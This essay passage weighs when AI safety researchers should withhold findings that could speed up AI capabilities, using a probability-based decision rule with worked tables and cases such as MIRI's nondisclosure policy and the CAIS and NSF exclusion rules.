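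The number of years ahead matters less when the steps to a result are already clear, as they were for Szilard after the discovery of fission. The number of unknown steps is therefore probably a better guide to a forecast's reliability than the number of years.

Conferences could collect the missing data with little effort. *Rejoinder* (2026), a reply to comments on the ICML ranking experiment, mentions a proposal to ask authors to predict their papers' long-term impact. Organisers could similarly ask authors of safety papers for the probability that their work will contribute to a specified capability gain within five years. They would need to keep the answers private, so that authors had no reason to play down the risk, and then check the outcome for every paper, including those that had raised no concern.

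## How accurate a forecast must be to guide a decision about one paper

How accurate a forecast must be depends on what the author stands to lose by ignoring it and by acting on it. Forecasters in the measured tests were often wrong, but an author can sensibly act on a warning that is probably false, just as homeowners buy fire insurance although most houses never burn down.

### The decision rule

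Let p be the chance that a paper leads to a large capability side effect, and r the counterfactual share of that effect. H is the harm the whole effect would do, and B is the benefit lost if the author holds the paper back. Holding it back pays when:

p × r × H > B

H and B need a common unit, such as weeks of safety progress. Only their ratio matters, because the rule can be written as H/B > 1/(p × r). *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* similarly argues that RLHF both improves alignment and speeds up AI, and that people should compare the two effects instead of sorting techniques into safe and dangerous ones.

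The usual argument for a low r is that somebody else will soon do the same work. *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research* puts the likely delay at six months or less. If the harm from a side effect builds up evenly over five years, a six-month head start accounts for a tenth of it, so r is 0.1. The post's author had given up ambitious capability projects out of caution and always saw someone else carry them out soon afterwards, but many people could presumably have had those ideas. The author knew of no systematic study of the question and suspected that researchers might accept the argument because they want to continue their work.

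If another group will publish the same safety result in six months, holding it back prevents only six months of its harm and loses only six months of its benefits. An author who multiplies the harm by 0.1 to account for rediscovery but counts the whole benefit therefore overstates the case for publishing. The right multipliers for harm and benefit can differ, for instance if a company would find the method for itself but not tell safety researchers.

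*Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* points to a similar inconsistency. The post says it is hard to believe all at once that outsiders can easily improve the skills AI needs for alignment research, that these skills overlap with general capabilities, and that companies have already made all the easy capability gains. A critic replied that one of the last speakers of Ainu, a language of northern Japan, could make a model much better at debating ethics in Ainu without being able to make it better at debating ethics in general. So a project can be neglected and still have a low r, but only if its neglected part is separate from the part that companies care about.

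### A worked example

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 safety papers will have a large side effect, and that a forecaster flags 70% of those and 10% of the rest.

| | Large side effect | No large side effect | Total | Chance of a large side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 7 | 99 | 106 | 6.6% |
| Not flagged | 3 | 891 | 894 | 0.34% |
| All papers | 10 | 990 | 1,000 | 1% |

More than 90% of flags are false alarms, but a flagged paper is still about 20 times as likely as an unflagged one to have a large side effect.

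When r is 0.1, holding back a flagged paper is worthwhile only if H is more than about 150 times B. For an unflagged paper, H would have to be about 3,000 times B. The forecast therefore changes the decision only when the ratio of H to B is between these two values. Below that range, the author should publish even flagged papers, and above it, the author should hold back all papers.

If H is 500 times B, holding back the 106 flagged papers loses 106 B and prevents 7 × 0.1 × 500 B = 350 B of harm. Holding back all 1,000 would lose 1,000 B and prevent 500 B of harm. If H is only 100 times B, holding back even the flagged papers is a mistake, because it loses 106 B and prevents 70 B of harm.

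This forecaster flags harmful papers seven times as readily as harmless ones. The same arithmetic gives the ratio a forecaster needs before acting on a flag pays, again with r at 0.1 and a base rate of 1%:

| Harm relative to benefit (H/B) | Chance of a side effect needed | How many times as readily the forecaster must flag harmful papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 1 |
| 500 | 2% | 2 |
| 200 | 5% | 5 |
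| 100 | 10% | 11 |
| 50 | 20% | 25 |
| 20 | 50% | 99 |

At 1,000, the base rate alone justifies holding a paper back. At 10 or below, holding it back would not be justified even if the side effect were certain to occur, because r × H would be no more than B.

A forecast made before publication would probably have a ratio below seven. The program that predicted clinical citations had a ratio of about five, assuming it was equally good at finding cited papers and avoiding false alarms, and it used two years of reactions to each paper. The language-processing researchers who chose between pairs of ideas did no better than chance, which corresponds to a ratio of about one.

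### Changing the assumptions

Each row below changes one assumption in the example and leaves the others alone:

| Change | Chance for a flagged paper | Hold flagged papers if H/B exceeds | Hold unflagged papers if H/B exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6% | 150 | 3,000 |
| Base rate of 0.1% | 0.7% | 1,440 | 30,000 |
| Base rate of 5% | 27% | 37 | 580 |
| Flags 90% of harmful papers | 8.3% | 120 | 8,900 |
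| Flags 20% of harmful papers | 2.0% | 505 | 1,120 |
| Flags 1% of harmless papers | 41% | 24 | 3,280 |
| r of 0.5 | 6.6% | 30 | 600 |

Reducing false alarms improves the value of a flag much more than catching more harmful papers does. Harmless papers are so common that flagging even a tenth of them produces far more false alarms than correct warnings. Catching more harmful papers mainly makes it safer to publish the unflagged ones.

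The base rate matters as much as the forecaster's skill, but nobody has measured it, and well-known cases such as RLHF cannot supply it.

### Heavy tails

The example gives every large side effect the same H, which is unrealistic in a field where a few findings have far larger effects than the rest. Suppose nine of the ten harmful papers do 100 units of harm each and the tenth does 10,000. A forecaster who flags the nine and misses the tenth has a 90% hit rate on harmful papers but has caught only 8% of the harm.

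An author's own record is also a poor guide to whether the next paper will have a large side effect. If 1% of papers have one, an author who publishes five has a 95% chance of seeing none. If the rate is 5%, the chance is still 77%, so five harmless papers are little evidence for the lower rate. An author would need about 300 harmless papers in a row to be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. This also assumes that the next paper resembles the earlier ones, which is false by definition if it reports a major finding and they reported minor ones.

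In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan point out that benefits are heavy-tailed too, which makes the argument hard to apply. A breakthrough on superposition might do 100 times as much harm as an ordinary paper and 100 times as much good, leaving H/B unchanged. A finding's importance is therefore a reason to spend longer on the decision, but not by itself a reason to hold the finding back. An author who has found one more circuit of a familiar kind can reasonably spend almost no time deciding.

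### Missing feedback and MIRI's private research

Holding papers back also prevents forecasters from learning whether they were right. If the forecaster in the example withholds all 106 flagged papers, they see only the three side effects among the 894 published papers. They would see the same thing if those three papers were the only harmful ones and every flag were false. Someone could publish a random sample of the flagged papers to find out, but that would mean accepting the risk that withholding them was meant to avoid.

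For example, the AI safety institute MIRI announced in its *2018 Update* (2018) that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless staff decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. The policy covered projects that MIRI had started in 2017, including a search for an alternative to gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments that trains today's neural networks. MIRI wanted a method that would be transparent and easier to align from the start.

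Soares, who led MIRI, explained the risk with two comparisons. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds, so that users know how large the error could be. It makes calculations safer but no faster, and a theory of alignment that resembled it would be safe to publish. Researchers relied on probability theory, however, to discover machine learning, even though a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking much about probability. MIRI could not tell which of the two its own insights would resemble, and thought it "very difficult to predict in advance" what other ideas they might lead to. It concluded that it should delay publication, possibly for a very long time.

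In terms of the decision rule, MIRI thought B was small. Few outsiders used its theories or understood why it worked on them, and writing them up took time away from research. Secrecy also had a direct benefit. Researchers said they had been shying away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet considered, and that they thought more freely at closed retreats. Because MIRI worked so far from the mainstream, r would probably have been high if the project had succeeded.

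MIRI also expected substantial drawbacks. Hiring researchers and raising money would be harder, and it would get less feedback from scientists elsewhere. On balance, it still expected the policy to speed up its research considerably.

Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the project Soares had been most excited about had "largely failed". He and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work, partly because progress was too slow. Soares did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory.

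Outside critics might have helped answer that question and might have found any flaw in the theory sooner. But MIRI had trouble interesting outsiders even in the work it did publish, so openness might have changed little. The slow progress is also weak evidence against the policy, since nobody ran the same project in the open for comparison.

The case is even weaker evidence about whether the secrecy was necessary. A project that did not produce a working alternative to gradient descent probably had little that capability researchers could use, so MIRI's main fear may have been mistaken. But failed projects can contain useful parts, and outsiders cannot check whether this one did.

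### Acting on a poor forecast

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano argues that we should by default expect safety research to contribute only a small part of capability progress, because safety researchers are few and are not trying to speed AI up, and because each extra person adds less in a crowded field. He allows that the details of a particular case can overturn this. He also considers it "unrealistic and deeply unstable" to rely on nobody else thinking of RLHF, which amounts to saying that r falls over time for any technique with obvious uses.

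Oliver Habryka replied in the comments with an argument from heavy tails, warning that anyone estimating the effect of the single biggest AI product has a decent chance of guessing too low. Although his and Christiano's estimates for RLHF still differ by a fair amount, their general arguments are compatible. Christiano's argument is a good reason to give an ordinary safety paper a small p, but a much weaker reason once somebody has named a specific use for a specific result.

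Neel Nanda worries more about the harm done by forecasting itself. He thinks trying to trace indirect effects paralyses people, especially newcomers, whose first projects are very unlikely to affect capabilities. He would ask only whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher without also leading to a better understanding of models. Suppose this narrow question flags 40% of harmful papers and 1% of harmless ones. In the example, it would flag about 14 papers, of which four (29%) would be harmful. Each warning would deserve much more attention than the original forecaster's, but the question would miss six harmful papers instead of three.

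The missed papers would mostly be ones that inspire other people's work. Potts's examples of improvements that came from studying attention suggest that such effects can be large. A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post accepted that almost no individual accounts for even 0.1% of the differences in capability progress, but guessed, without offering data, that publishing norms across the field could change the speed of that progress by about 10%. If so, authors who each reasonably ignore their own indirect effects could together have a considerable effect. Another commenter, who also offered no data, argued instead that publishing interpretability research should help safety more in relative terms, because so many more people work on capabilities than on interpretability.

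Soares wants researchers to keep work private if it could significantly advance the most capable systems. If he had what he calls "magic coordination powers", he would create a large interpretability community that shared everything internally, published nothing, and promised not to use its findings for capabilities until people understood intelligence much better. Such a community would keep much of the benefit of sharing, so B would be small and even a weak forecast could justify secrecy.

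Such a community would be difficult to set up. Another contributor to the post noted that safety organisations had little infrastructure for exchanging secrets. The contributor suggested that, without vetting and formal confidentiality agreements, they might at least need stronger norms of secrecy and non-binding agreements based on honour. A commenter pointed out that Anthropic, then the biggest publisher of interpretability research, had made no commitment to avoid advancing capabilities. The community would lose much of the field's work if it excluded Anthropic, but the promise would mean little if Anthropic were a member. Szilard's plan failed in 1939 after one laboratory refused to join, and far more groups work on interpretability than were involved in his plan.

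One commenter thought that secrecy makes sense for a physicist who has a specific reason to think fission could produce a bomb, but that withholding physics in general because someone might "vaguely" use it for one would achieve almost nothing. In the rule, p stays near the base rate unless there is a specific reason, rather than a vague worry, to raise it for one paper.

Hobbhahn and Chan would vary the level of caution by type of work. They are most cautious about foundational insights, because these can change how people design or train models. They worry less about methods that detect things inside a model, such as probing, and least about further evidence for a known finding.

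Their more useful proposal is to share results in stages, first with a few trusted people, then on a specialist forum, and later in a preprint or at a conference. They think most of the direct benefit for alignment comes from a fairly small group working on similar topics. If a private draft keeps 80% of the benefit and nobody leaks it, B falls to a fifth of its original value, and holding back a flagged paper is worthwhile once H is about 30 times the full benefit, rather than 150 times.

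An author can also switch projects before there is anything to publish. Nanda and Stephen Casper both think that if work is too risky to publish, it would often have been better to do something else. An author who switches at the start gives up only the difference in value between the two projects, but has to forecast the side effects of a result before knowing what it is.

### Rules for whole categories

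Some organisations avoid forecasting the effects of individual papers by excluding a type of research. The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, says on its page *CAIS AI Safety Research* that it does not pursue research that makes models safer by improving their underlying general capabilities.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) applied a similar rule to *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a grant programme it funded with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research* reports that the programme excluded proposals that improve safety "primarily as a downstream effect" of better performance on standard measures, such as accuracy on ordinary tasks.

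Rules like these are easy to apply, everyone who applies them gets the same answer, and they make it harder for an author to argue that a favourite project is an exception. But both rules concern how a project makes models safer, so a project can pass and still help someone else build a more capable system. The NSF programme explicitly welcomed work on reverse-engineering the internal logic of models, so a proposal to study induction heads could have qualified.

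The Center for AI Safety's own list of research includes *Representation Engineering*, whose methods other researchers later used to improve reasoning. It also includes several capability benchmarks, such as *Humanity's Last Exam*. Benchmarks do not break the rule, because they do not make models more capable, but developers can use them to measure progress, as DeepSeek did with MATH-500.

Some projects fit the rules more easily. NSF funded one on learning systems with precise mathematical safety guarantees, which is similar to Soares's example of interval arithmetic. A funder that supported only such work would probably cause few side effects, but would also give up most of the research that could explain how language models work.

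Categories also go out of date. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* argues that whether research is beneficial or harmful depends on the other research around it. Probing, for instance, looked like a low-risk category in 2023, before Goodfire turned it into a training method. An organisation that uses a rule based on categories therefore needs to review it regularly.

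A paper's category works better as a starting estimate of its risk than as a final judgment. Suppose that 5% of foundational papers have large side effects, but only 0.1% of papers on detection methods do. If the forecaster from the worked example flags one paper of each kind, the foundational paper has a 27% chance of a large side effect and the detection paper has a 0.7% chance. That difference could justify holding back the foundational paper while still publishing the detection paper.

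### Recording numerical forecasts

Some people in AI safety have proposed that researchers write down numerical estimates of how much sooner their work might bring dangerous AI and how much sooner it might bring a solution to alignment. At present, people mostly compare impressions of these effects.

If reviewers gave separate numbers for p, r and H/B, they could at least see where they disagree. Two reviewers might both recommend publication, even though one believes a side effect is unlikely and the other believes it would happen anyway. If a company used the method within a year, the first reviewer would have reason to reconsider, but the second might not.

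Large side effects may be too rare for authors to score their forecasts quickly. At a base rate of 1%, only about one in 100 papers would have a large side effect. Even over many papers, the forecaster in the worked example would have a Brier score only 4% better than someone who answered "1%" every time. Authors could learn faster by also forecasting more common events, such as whether a capability paper will use their method within two years. Nobody can score H and B in this way, so they would remain matters of judgment.

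Records would be especially useful for withheld results. If an author notes the date of a finding and another group later publishes the same result, the gap between the dates directly measures the head start that r depends on. The effects of the other group's publication are also evidence about p. Researchers could therefore recover some of the feedback they lose by withholding results, as long as somebody eventually opens the records.

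*differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* recommends that people doing risky research commit in advance to a policy for handling dangerous information. For instance, a team could agree to show a result only to trusted colleagues if its estimate of p exceeds 2%. Teams with the same policy could still decide differently. If five teams independently make the same finding and estimate p at 1%, 3%, 5%, 8% and 12%, four will hold it back, but the most optimistic will make it available to everyone by publishing. If the teams privately compared their recorded estimates first, the most optimistic team would see how far its estimate was from the others.
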